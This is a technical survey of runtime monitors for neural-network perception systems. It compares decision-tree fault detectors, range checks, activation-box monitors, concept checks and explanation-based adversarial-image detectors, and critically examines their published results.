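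Geissler and colleagues report true negative rates of 99.6% to 99.8%, but such rates can be very high even if the tree flags one normal run in 20 as faulty. They calculated a separate rate for each kind of fault, so a run with blur presumably counts as a negative in the rate for noise.

The extra time depends on the size of the monitored network. With the few selected features, monitoring added between 0.3% and 1.6% to the running time of the object-detection networks. It added 10.7% for ResNet and 53.8% for AlexNet, which do far less computation. After a memory fault, summing the feature maps can itself produce an infinite or invalid value. This happened in 0.2% to 5.1% of cases, but such values are easy to detect.

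### The same faults with a network as the detector

Geissler and colleagues also trained neural networks to do the same job as the decision tree, detecting faults in Yolo on the Kitti dataset. This is a rare direct comparison between readable and opaque detectors of the same faults. The figures again include only detections that identified the right kind of fault.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
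|---|---|---|
| Network with no hidden layer | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 64 units | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Network with three such layers | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Full tree, with 825 features available | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Reduced tree, with three features on average | 92.6% | 97.3% |

(The paper prints the recall of the three-layer network as a second precision figure, evidently by mistake.)

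Both trees beat all three networks on both measures, although one might expect a detector that people can read to be less accurate. Hidden layers improved the networks' precision but, according to Geissler and colleagues, made them less explainable. Even the deepest network was slightly worse than a tree with about three features.

This comparison doesn't establish that trees are better at this task in general. It covers only one of the eight combinations of network and data set. The tree results are averages over ten training runs, while the paper gives a single pair of figures for each network and no spread. The researchers adjusted the learning rate, but they say the networks were harder to tune and slow to train, which was one of their reasons for preferring trees. Precision was still rising with each added layer, so a larger or better-tuned network might have matched the trees.

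The features may also have favoured the tree. Because tanh levels off, a sum of 10³⁰ produces almost the same feature as a sum of 40 when the upper bound is 10. A tree only has to compare that feature with a threshold. A network with no hidden layer has to add up all its weighted inputs, and one extreme feature among 825 can contribute no more than its own weight. FACER doesn't apply tanh to its sums, so huge values remain huge. The networks in the table used FACER's 64-unit layer but not its inputs, so their results are weak evidence of how FACER itself would have done.

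Geissler and colleagues say that their full tree outperforms the published results of Schorn and colleagues. The tree's highest precision and recall for silent data corruption are 97.6% and 99.4%, compared with 97.29% and 99.03% for the older method. This gap of a few tenths of a percentage point doesn't mean much, because the two teams monitored different networks and the older figures are for bit flips alone.

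The comparison is still useful evidence against the view that a detector must be opaque to be accurate. Once somebody had found good features, hidden layers weren't needed. But the reduced tree, which is easier to read than the full one, has roughly triple the error rates. The share of missed faults rises from 0.9% to 2.7%, and the share of wrong alarms from 2.7% to 7.4%.

### Whether people can read the tree

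A network with 825 inputs and 64 hidden units has 52,800 weights in its first layer alone. The reduced tree for the same task uses about three features. A tree with few features can still be large, though, because it can test the same feature repeatedly with different thresholds.

Geissler and colleagues measure the complexity of their trees by the number of features and monitored layers. They don't report the depth or the number of leaves, the end points that hold the verdicts. Their pruning rule removes a branch unless it reduces the mixing of verdicts by at least 0.00001 to 0.00002 for each leaf it adds. With five verdicts, the mixing can't start above 0.8, so the rule alone would permit at least 40,000 leaves. The real trees may well be far smaller, but without the depth or leaf count, readers can't tell whether they are simulatable.

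The tree's size arguably matters less than it seems. If a run passes through 20 questions about three features, the answers can only narrow each feature down to a range. The reason for the verdict then fits in one line, such as "the first feature was above 0.93, the second was between 0.20 and 0.48 and the third was below 0.51". This holds for any tree with three features, however deep it is. A developer can check each condition against the recorded activations, but if the ranges are very narrow, the line may be true and still not make much sense.

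A developer could draw a detector that uses two features as a map, with one feature along each side and a colour for each verdict. Geissler and colleagues found pairs of features that were good enough for every design except AlexNet. But a developer could also draw a neural network with two inputs this way, so the readability comes more from having very few, clearly defined inputs than from the tree. The paper doesn't report results for a network trained on only the three selected features, which would have been a useful comparison.

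How useful the features are depends on the reader. A high value for the top quantile of a late layer means that some filter responded more strongly, in total, than any filter in that layer did during normal runs. This justifies an alarm, and an engineer can act on it, but it doesn't identify the filter or the part of the image, because the sums and quantiles discard both. A driver would get nothing from the value and would be helped more by the verdict "memory fault" or "blur". However, the networks in the table gave the same kind of verdict, so this benefit doesn't require a readable detector.

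Geissler and colleagues also say that the tree allows intuitively interpretable statements about the inner workings of the monitored network. The tree describes the detector exactly, but conclusions about the monitored network are less certain, because the search found several combinations of features that worked about equally well. Someone who read only one tree might think the layers it uses had a special role, when others would have worked about as well. The general pattern of one early and one late layer is better supported, because it appeared in most of the networks.

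Nobody asked engineers or drivers to use the tree, so the claim that people can understand it rests on its structure. A study could test this claim by giving engineers a set of alarms and asking them to predict the verdict, find the cause or spot a detector with a deliberate defect. Half of the engineers would have the tree, and the rest would have only a score.

The tests also used the same kinds of fault as the training, so they don't show how the tree would handle unfamiliar ones. FACER did badly on excess brightness when its training left that fault out. The tree might do better, since a value outside the normal bounds is suspicious whatever the cause, or it might classify an unfamiliar fault as normal. A person who can read the tree could at least work out that it would miss any unfamiliar fault that leaves the two or three chosen quantiles within the ranges it classifies as normal.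 That is probably the best practical argument for the small tree, though Geissler and colleagues don't make it.

### Simple thresholds

A range check is much simpler than a decision tree. It records the largest activation that each layer produces in normal runs and raises an alarm when a later activation in that layer exceeds it. The rule is easy to understand, and it suits bit flips in high exponent bits because they produce very large values.

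In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) found that a network's resistance to faults depends on the number format, the values and the types of layer, among other things. They also proposed two efficient protections. In workshop slides published by CMC (2020), Karthik Pattabiraman, one of the researchers, names a hardware approach, which duplicates only selected parts, and a software approach, which looks for symptoms of an error. Geissler and colleagues, who include Pattabiraman, object that range checks miss subtler errors such as those from input faults. Range checks can miss these because noise can cause a bulk shift without a peak shift, moving every sum a little without pushing any activation past its maximum.

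Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, tried to make simple rules more effective. Their detector adds up all of a convolutional layer's activations and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold is the average total for normal runs plus six standard deviations. For instance, if the totals average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, the threshold is 1,300. They take both the average and the standard deviation from the layer with the highest average, so the check is looser for the other layers.

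They tested it on a small ResNet with 4,160 permanent faults, each a flipped bit in a random weight. This single threshold caught about 98.6% of the runs in which a fault changed the answer. In about a third of its alarms, the fault had not changed the answer. The faults it missed produced totals that looked normal, and a different threshold would hardly have helped.

For those faults, Turco and colleagues added a second check, which measures the gap between the classifier's two highest class scores. They had noticed that faults changed the classifier's answer only when this gap was small. If the gap falls below a set limit, the classifier runs a set of test images with known answers, and a single wrong answer signals a fault. With about 21 test images, the two checks together caught 99.67% of the runs in which the answer changed.

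The second check adds more computation than running every image through the classifier twice would. About 5.5% of images trigger it, and each time the classifier has to run on 21 test images, which adds an average of 0.055 × 21 ≈ 1.2 runs per image. The developers can use fewer test images, but some faults will then go undetected.

In return, an alarm comes with unusually good evidence, a test image that the classifier used to get right and now gets wrong. A developer can conclude from this that something is broken without knowing what any activation means. The method works for permanent faults, such as a damaged weight. It misses brief errors that are gone by the time the test images run, and it can't detect a dirty lens because the test images don't come through the camera.

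Researchers still train detector networks, even though simple rules can do this well, partly because rules take human effort to write. Vassiliadis, Parasyris and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial neural networks for online error detection*, used small networks to check the results of ordinary programs for hardware errors. They point out that a developer who writes such a check by hand must know the program well and balance accuracy against overhead. Their networks needed little manual work and found 94.85% of the faults. They added an average of 6.45% in processor cycles, including those spent repeating suspect calculations.

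Vassiliadis and colleagues also assume that the detector itself runs on reliable hardware, which is easier to arrange for a small detector. FACER's 369,216 weights would occupy nearly 12 million bits as 32-bit numbers, compared with 32 bits for a threshold, and a flip in any of FACER's bits could affect the detector.

Recent work uses both approaches. ESupNNet, from 2026, uses a network that takes all the classifier's scores as input. Turco and colleagues use the same scores but need only the gap between the top two, because they use test images to make the final decision. The published detection rates don't show which choice is better, because the teams used different classifiers and number formats. ESupNNet needs only the scores and produces its result immediately, while the simpler rules require access to the classifier's layers and time to run the test images.

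## Monitors that check explicit rules on activations, concepts or system states

A range check keeps one maximum for a whole layer, but a finer check keeps a record for each neuron, the unit that computes a single activation. The finer check raises an alarm when a layer's neurons behave in a way they never did in training. Researchers call detectors of this kind runtime monitors. They are mainly meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. For example, a network trained only on cars and cyclists will misclassify a scooter, because its only possible outputs are "car" and "cyclist".

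The network's confidence is unreliable in such cases. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave some digit a probability of at least 0.95.

### Patterns of active neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a neuron counts as on if its activation is above zero. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the on/off pattern of one late layer for every image that the network classified correctly, with a separate collection for each class. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's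 pattern isn't in the collection for the predicted class.

The monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ neurons, because requiring an exact match would cause too many alarms. If a stored pattern of three neurons is 001 and γ is 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, one stored pattern covers 41 patterns when γ is 1 and 821 when γ is 2.

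On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 119 of 10,000 validation images. The published percentages correspond to 766 alarms with γ = 0, 82 of them for real errors, and 60 alarms with γ = 2, 19 of them for real errors. The extra tolerance therefore raised precision from 11% to 32% but cut recall from 69% to 16%. In a second test, on traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign. With γ = 3, about 55% of its alarms were for real errors. The published percentages are consistent with only 11 alarms on 240 images, so the 55% probably represents six errors.

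Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a learned detector because when it reports an unseen pattern, that pattern really is missing from the collection, whatever the test data looked like. A detector network offers no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the pattern, and the monitored network's answer may still be right, as it was for 41 of the 60 alarms on digits.

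The method is also limited in practice to about 200 neurons, because it stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes later work that instead stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on graphics processors.

On/off patterns also ignore the size of an activation. If a flipped bit turns an activation of 0.01 into 10³⁰, the pattern still records the neuron as on. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits for each neuron to record which of several intervals its activation falls in.

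### Boxes around normal activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the lowest and highest value of each neuron instead. They build the monitor in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record the activations of a layer near the output. Leave out the images that the network gets wrong.
2. Sort the recorded activations by class.
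3. Within each class, group similar activations into clusters. The program tries more and more clusters until another one brings little improvement.
4. For each cluster, note the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box, with one dimension for each neuron.

In operation, the network predicts a class for the new image, and the monitor compares the image's activations with the boxes for that class. If the activations lie inside at least one box, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it rejects the prediction and outputs a warning.

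Suppose the layer has only two neurons, numbered 17 and 18, and the training set has three images of cars and three of cyclists, with one cluster for each class.

| Class | Activations of neurons 17 and 18 | Limits for neuron 17 | Limits for neuron 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (2.0, 0.5), (2.6, 0.7), (3.2, 0.9) | 2.0 to 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Cyclist | (0.4, 1.8), (0.7, 2.6), (1.1, 2.1) | 0.4 to 1.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |

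The network then classifies an image of a scooter as a car. Neuron 18's activation of 0.8 is within its limits for cars, but neuron 17's activation of 3.5 is above its limit of 3.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. An on/off monitor would have missed the scooter because both neurons are on for all seven images.

The box can also miss unfamiliar inputs. For the three cars, the two neurons rise together, but the box limits each neuron separately, so it accepts an input at (3.1, 0.5), where neuron 17 is high and neuron 18 is low. Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape, the octagon, which also limits the sum and difference of each pair of neurons. An octagon would reject this input because the difference between its neurons is 2.6, while the differences for the cars range from 1.5 to 2.3. But an octagon needs a much longer list of rules, since a layer of 40 neurons has 780 pairs. On handwritten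 digits, boxes in four layers found more unfamiliar images than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

In their main experiments, they trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and tested them on all of them. The data sets were handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Checking 10,000 digits took about 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. With a layer of 84 neurons, the on/off method ran out of memory. They report that building the boxes took 8 seconds and building the on/off monitor took 48, but the 8 seconds appear to exclude clustering, which took about 159 seconds.

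Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes. They also prove that every alarm is justified once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Nobody can check this for images that don't exist yet. To imitate convergence, they added the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which removed all false alarms, as the first proof guarantees. The larger boxes still caught almost as many unfamiliar images, which is the more informative result.

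Developers can also enlarge the boxes by a fixed proportion. For digits with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to avoid all false alarms on the test images. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

### Putting questions to a person

A box gives only a yes or a no. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced it with a distance from the centre of the cluster:

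distance = the largest value of |*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ| / *r*ᵢ over all neurons *i*

Here *p*ᵢ is the neuron's activation, *c*ᵢ is its value at the centre and *r*ᵢ is half the width of the box. The car cluster has its centre at (2.6, 0.7) and half-widths of 0.6 and 0.2. For the scooter, neuron 17 gives 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and neuron 18 gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the distance is 1.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance is above a limit, initially set to 1.

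After an alarm, the monitor shows a person the image and the distance, and the person enters the correct label. If the label is "car", the alarm was false. Once too many alarms are false, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the limit for cars. If the label is "scooter", the image goes into a collection of scooters. When the collection is large enough, a copy of the network learns the new class, and the monitor gets clusters for it.

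The experiments began with networks trained on about half the classes. Each monitor could query at most 5% of the images, or 10% for the set of handwritten letters and digits. The table gives precision, the share of queried images that the network had misclassified. The confidence rule queries an image whenever the network's top probability is below 0.9.

| Images | Distance | Boxes | Confidence rule |
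|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Clothes | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The distance did best on four of the five sets. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about half the images came from unknown classes at the start. Random choices of which images to ask about were right 48% of the time for digits and 50% for clothes, and plain boxes did only slightly better than that on clothes. Unfamiliar objects would be much rarer on a real road, so precision would probably be much lower. Lukina and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work.

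The method also assumes that somebody can give the right answer immediately. The paper points out that there may be no such person for medical images, and that a driver can hardly label scooters at 100 kilometres an hour. The method seems better suited to the paper's example of a household robot, which can wait for an answer.

A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Active Monitoring of Neural Networks* (2021), calls the monitor's questions interpretable. That is fair, since anyone can say what a photograph shows. But the only explanation the person gets for a question is the distance. To improve precision, the monitor usually calculates this distance from weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, which are even harder to name than single neurons.

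### A readable rule about unreadable numbers

An engineer can follow every step from the scooter's activations to the alarm, which went off because neuron 17 exceeded 3.2. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) doubt that such an explanation helps. They work on finding runways in images taken from landing aircraft, and they call rules on neuron values "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective".

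They compare such rules with traditional safety monitors. For these monitors, engineers first work out how a system could cause harm, and experts then write down the conditions that prevent it, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. An alarm means that one of these conditions no longer holds. The limit of 3.2, by contrast, is only the highest value among the training images of cars. Nobody knows what neuron 17 responds to, and it doesn't appear in any hazard analysis. One more photograph might have raised the limit to 3.6, in which case the scooter would have passed.

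In Lipton's terms, the box monitor is algorithmically transparent and may even be simulatable, because checking one box around 40 neurons takes only 80 comparisons, which a person could make in a few minutes. It is not decomposable, because its inputs are unlabelled neuron activations. The quantiles of Geissler and colleagues are somewhat better in this respect, since an engineer can at least say what each one measures.

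The objection is strong, but calling the alarm "uninformative" slightly overstates it. The alarm shows that no correctly classified car in the training data activated neuron 17 this strongly. A developer can look up the cars that came closest and compare them with the scooter. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that developers can treat a rising number of alarms as a sign that the world has changed and the network needs an update. This helps whoever maintains the training data, but a safety engineer can't use it to decide whether the car should brake.

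On/off patterns are harder to use in this way. A combination may be new even though each neuron's state is ordinary, so there may be no single neuron responsible. The developer can list the neurons that differ from the nearest stored pattern, but several stored patterns may be equally near and give different lists.

### Checks in named concepts

One reply to the objection is to state the checks in words. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) did this in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* for a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including trucks, ships and cats. They used 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "ears" and "metallic", and a list of those that belong to each class.

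The words come from CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on images with captions so that an image and its caption get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with lists of two numbers, an image at (3, 4) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 with "wheels" at (4, 3) and 3/5 = 0.6 with "ears" at (1, 0). The cosine with "wheels" is larger, so the check "wheels > ears" is true.

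CLIP normally scores the photograph itself, but Hu and colleagues wanted to know how the classifier represented it, so they trained a linear map from the classifier's last hidden activations to CLIP's embeddings. They represented each concept by averaging CLIP's embeddings of several captions. Comparing each of the 18 concepts with all 18 gives a grid of 324 true-or-false values for each image, but 18 of these compare a concept with itself, and half of the rest are the reverse of the other half.

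The detector keeps two summary grids for each class. The first marks the checks that are true for at least 60% of the images the classifier correctly assigns to the class, and the second does the same for images it wrongly assigns to that class. The detector raises an alarm if a new image's grid overlaps more with the second summary than with the first.

In the grids, trucks that the classifier recognised passed most of the expected checks, such as "metallic > ears". Checks involving "wheels" and "text" failed much more often among trucks that it had apparently misread at an early stage. Unlike neuron 17, these failures give developers something to act on, and they could respond by collecting more photographs of trucks with visible wheels or lettering.

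The method did less well as an alarm. It caught 74.0% of images from the fast method, one of the attacks that Metzen and colleagues had used, with false alarms on 5.7% of clean images. It caught 67.8% of images from a stronger attack that takes repeated small steps, with false alarms on 20.8% of clean images. The summaries came from the same attack as the test images, so these figures don't show how the method would handle a new attack. It caught only 9.7% of images from the ℓ₂ version of the stronger attack, but that version did little harm, since the classifier still got 96.3% of those images right.

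The results for ordinary mistakes are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of about 80%, but their table gives 16.3% as the overall share of mistakes caught. That figure conflicts with the shares for individual classes, which are all at least 50%, and we can't confirm from those shares whether it is a simple misprint. The class figures are based on about 41 mistakes, or roughly four per class. The detector also flagged 92% of the correct answers for horses and similar animals.

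Even a correct alarm is harder to read than the checks behind it. The verdict depends on the overlap of whole grids, so it usually can't be reduced to an explanation like "a truck without wheels". The checks also only compare concepts, so "tail > beak" was true for many trucks even though trucks have neither.

The concept names depend on CLIP. If "wheels > ears" is false for a truck, the classifier may have missed the wheels, the linear map may have lost them, or CLIP's numbers for "wheels" may represent something else, such as roads. The map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers, so it loses some information. CLIP classified 98.8% of the ordinary test images correctly, but Hu and colleagues found that its accuracy under changes in brightness was 14.8%. A safety engineer who relies on the label "wheels" is therefore trusting another large network, and the familiar word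 may make that easier to forget.

CLIP might also do better without the concepts. It correctly classified 145 of the 163 test images that the classifier got wrong. Raising an alarm whenever the two networks disagreed would have caught at least those 145 errors (89%), with false alarms on only about 40 of more than 4,800 correct answers. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow to run alongside the classifier, whereas their detector needs only the linear map and the stored grids. But on ordinary photographs, the readable checks seem to lose a good deal of accuracy in exchange for that speed.

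### Checks derived from written specifications

The other response is to monitor the things that safety requirements are about, instead of activations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of a research agenda. The proposal uses a symbolic world model, an explicit record of the objects around a vehicle, with their positions and relations. Engineers would derive each check from a written requirement and apply it to this record rather than to "opaque neural activations".

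Suppose a car must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If the world model estimates the gap at 35 metres, the monitor raises an alarm and can display both distances. A driver understands the reason, and an engineer can trace the rule back to the requirement. The box monitor's alarms can't be broken down in this way.

Building such a monitor takes a lot of work. Somebody has to turn phrases such as "maintain a safe distance" into exact conditions that allow for speed, weather and uncertainty. Language models can draft these conditions, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a well-formed formula can still misstate the requirement, so people and independent tools have to check it. The monitor must also be able to observe everything the rule mentions, so it can't check rules about future behaviour or hidden physical states. Other rules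 take too long to evaluate. Some limits have to come from tests, which don't give a formal guarantee. The car also needs a simpler, verified controller that can take over after an alarm. The agenda cites working examples of several of these parts but doesn't test the whole design.

The harder problem is that the world model comes from the same kind of perception network whose errors the monitor is supposed to catch. If the network misses a pedestrian, the world model contains no pedestrian, and every rule about keeping clear of pedestrians is satisfied. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that later reasoning can be formally correct about a world model that is physically wrong. They want perception networks to pass on their uncertainty and evidence along with each object, but a network that misses a pedestrian may still report high confidence that the road is empty.

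A direct specification for perception would solve this, but usually nobody can write one. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Dario and colleagues note that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions and can only supply examples. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues adds that an ordinary monitor can read the true state of the system it checks, whereas a perception monitor has no access to the truth about whether an object is there, so it can't directly detect a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong label or a wrong size.

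Partial specifications are still possible. The tutorial lists three indirect checks that need no access to activations: comparing the camera with another sensor, applying knowledge such as the laws of motion, and comparing results over time. If a network that processes ten images a second places a pedestrian 5 metres away in one image and 35 metres away in the next, the pedestrian would have to move at 300 metres per second. A monitor can flag this error without a definition of a pedestrian, and the reason for the alarm is easy to understand.

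However, checks over time can be slow. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 10 metres while a monitor waits for five more images. These checks also miss errors that stay the same. A pedestrian whom the network never detects doesn't jump or vanish in its output, so only another sensor or a check on the activations could reveal the mistake. If the scene pushed neuron 17 outside its box, an activation monitor could raise an alarm even if nobody had specified what a pedestrian looks like, but the engineer would again know only which neuron triggered it.

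## Detecting adversarial images from explanations of the classifier

If an adversarial perturbation makes a classifier label a photograph of a car as a cat, something in the classifier's activations must support that label, even when nobody can see the perturbation. Several research teams have used this to detect adversarial images by computing an explanation of the classifier's answer and checking whether the explanation looks normal.

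### Scores for each unit's contribution

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used Shapley values, which come from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that unit, over every order in which the units could be added. The calculation uses a typical value in place of a unit's real activation until that unit is added.

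Suppose a layer has two units, A and B. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 10% with neither unit included, 50% with only A, 20% with only B and 90% with both. If A is added first, it raises the probability by 40 points and B then raises it by another 40. If B is added first, it raises the probability by 10 points and A then raises it by 70. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 55 points for A and 25 for B. These add up to the 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

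Fidel and colleagues applied this to the last layer before the output, which has 64 units in their CIFAR-10 classifier. Since 64 units can join in about 10⁸⁹ orders, they used SHAP software to approximate the values. Each unit gets one score for each of the ten classes, and these 640 scores make up the image's "signature". A detector network with three hidden layers uses the signature to classify the image as adversarial or not.

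To train and test it, they ran a range of attacks and kept only the images that made the classifier give the wrong answer the attack was aiming for. Every image labeled "adversarial" had therefore caused a wrong answer, which wasn't true of the images used for Metzen and colleagues' detector. The CIFAR-10 test used 9,339 normal and 7,995 adversarial images. The AUC, the ranking measure from the FACER tests in which guessing gives 0.5, was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits.

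Fidel and colleagues then left each attack out of training in turn and tested the detector on the omitted attack. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. They take this as support for their view that the signatures capture an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. But they counted the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ versions of an attack as separate attacks, so the detector could still train on one version when they left out the other.

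A person can view a signature as a grid, with a row for each unit and a column for each class. Red cells mark units that pushed the classifier towards a class, and blue cells mark units that pushed it away. In one example, normal cars shared five distinctive rows. A car image that an attack had altered so that the classifier labelled it a cat kept only two of these rows and gained part of a red patch typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the attack changed the fragile features and left the robust ones unchanged, though they call this speculation. Nobody has identified what the units represent, and the detector may have relied on a different part of the grid.

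### An explanation of which network?

The signature explains the classifier by showing which units favoured "cat". The alarm comes from the detector network, which uses about 199,000 weights to turn the 640 scores into a single number. Explaining the alarm would require finding out which scores the detector responded to and why they indicate an attack. Fidel and colleagues don't attempt this, so their alarm may be as hard to understand as one from a network that reads activations directly.

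It is also unclear how much the explanation adds. SHAP computes all 640 scores from the 64 activations and a fixed set of comparison values, so the scores can't contain any information about the image that the activations lack. That information might still be in a more useful form in the scores. Training the same detector on the raw activations would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

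The last step doesn't have to be a neural network, because Fidel and colleagues say that any standard classifier could classify the signatures. A small decision tree would at least show which scores led to the alarm. In their two-dimensional map of the signatures, the normal images formed ten separate clusters, one for each class, and the adversarial images formed another, so a fairly simple rule might be enough to detect the adversarial images.

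Other detectors use heat maps of the image instead of scores for units. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, gave a detector network the image and a map of how strongly each pixel affected the classifier's answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, used four kinds of heat map. A separate convolutional network processes each map, and a fifth processes the image. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, combines the five results. A person can look at the heat maps and see which of the five networks flagged the image, but cannot tell why they flagged it.

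This case includes a comparison without the explanations. On CIFAR-10, the whole ensemble had an AUC of at least 0.98 for all eight attacks. The network that read only the image did just as well on ℓ∞ attacks, but its AUC on ℓ₂ attacks was between 0.83 and 0.97. So the heat maps seem to have helped mainly with ℓ₂ attacks.

Wang and colleagues also found that a version trained on a single ℓ∞ attack had an AUC of 0.49 on ℓ₂ attacks, about the same as guessing. With one attack of each type in the training data, the AUC was at least 0.98 on new attacks of both types. These findings are a reason to be cautious about the leave-one-out results for SHAP signatures, because the training data there always included similar attacks. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.83 on an attack that changes only three pixels, which belongs to neither type.

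*FeatureLens* (2025) does explain its detector, which takes statistics of the image as input, such as the proportion of medium-fine detail. SHAP then scores how much each statistic contributed to the detector's decision. Statistics about fine and coarse detail and about changes in brightness mattered most for three types of detector. A developer can therefore tell which measurable property of the image led to an alarm. This doesn't show how the classifier went wrong, because the statistics describe the image, not the classifier's activations.

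### Comparing the image with a picture

In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) wanted an explanation that a person could check by eye. Their bag-of-visual-words (BoW) classifier compares each part of an image with a stored set of typical activations, called codewords, each paired with a picture.

To learn the codewords, they first train an ordinary classifier and group each class's training images by their average activations in the last convolutional layer. The centre of each group is a provisional codeword. They also train a generative adversarial network (GAN) to generate new images like those in the training set. For each provisional codeword, they search for a generated image whose activations are as close to it as possible. The activations of this image become the final codeword, and the image becomes its picture. They then train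 a new output layer to predict the class from the codewords' responses.

When a new image arrives, the classifier measures the distance *d* between the activations at each position and every codeword. The response of codeword *k* at that position is

response = exp(−100*d*ₖ²) / (the sum of exp(−100*d*ⱼ²) over all codewords *j*)

If two codewords are at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.02, their responses are 73% and 27%. The classifier averages each codeword's responses over all positions, and the picture comes from the codeword with the highest average.

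For a correctly classified car, the picture usually shows another car, often with a similar colour and orientation. If an attack makes the classifier label the car a cat, the picture usually shows a cat. A person who compares the picture with the input can tell that something is wrong, even though the perturbation is invisible.

The alarm still comes from a trained network, which turns the photograph and the picture into two lists of numbers and checks whether the lists are too far apart. The network used for CIFAR-10 has 20 layers and is hard to interpret. But a person who doesn't understand the network can still check an alarm by judging whether the two images show different kinds of thing.

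The picture may add less than it seems to, because the class name "cat" is enough for anyone looking at a photograph of a car to see that the label is wrong. A picture would be more helpful for classes that most people don't know by name, such as species of beetle. The picture also gives the second network something to compare with the photograph.

Nakka and Salzmann tested the method on handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Using codewords lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was between 0.96 and 1.00 when it was trained and tested on the same attack. After training on a version of the iterative method, its AUC for the fast method was 0.87, compared with almost 1.00 after training on the fast method itself, although Nakka and Salzmann say that its performance on unfamiliar attacks was virtually unaffected.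 The detector could also recognise out-of-distribution images without having seen any in training. With a classifier for house numbers, its AUC for CIFAR-10 images was 0.97.

Each codeword consists of the activations of a picture drawn by the GAN, so the picture corresponds directly to the codeword. But if the GAN can't draw a certain kind of truck, no codeword will represent it, and real trucks of that kind may match the wrong picture. The picture also doesn't show which of its details matter, so a codeword with a picture of a cat might respond to the fur or to the sofa behind it. Real training photographs could perhaps replace the drawings, but the paper reports no test of this. The test images were at most 32 pixels wide, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a street scene.

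### A re-test on faces

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, proposed a detector for face recognition that needs no second trained network. Their method, AmI, relies on the idea that a network should recognise people by features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. To find the neurons for noses, they paste other people's noses onto a face and note which neurons change a lot. Then they paste one nose onto several faces and note which neurons change little. The neurons on both lists count as nose neurons.

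AmI then runs a copy of the face network that strengthens the neurons for facial features and weakens the others. If the copy names a different person than the original does, AmI raises an alarm. A person can read this rule, see both names and look up which neurons belong to which feature. But the alarm doesn't show which of the altered neurons changed the answer. Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of images from seven kinds of attack, with false alarms on 9.9% of ordinary faces.

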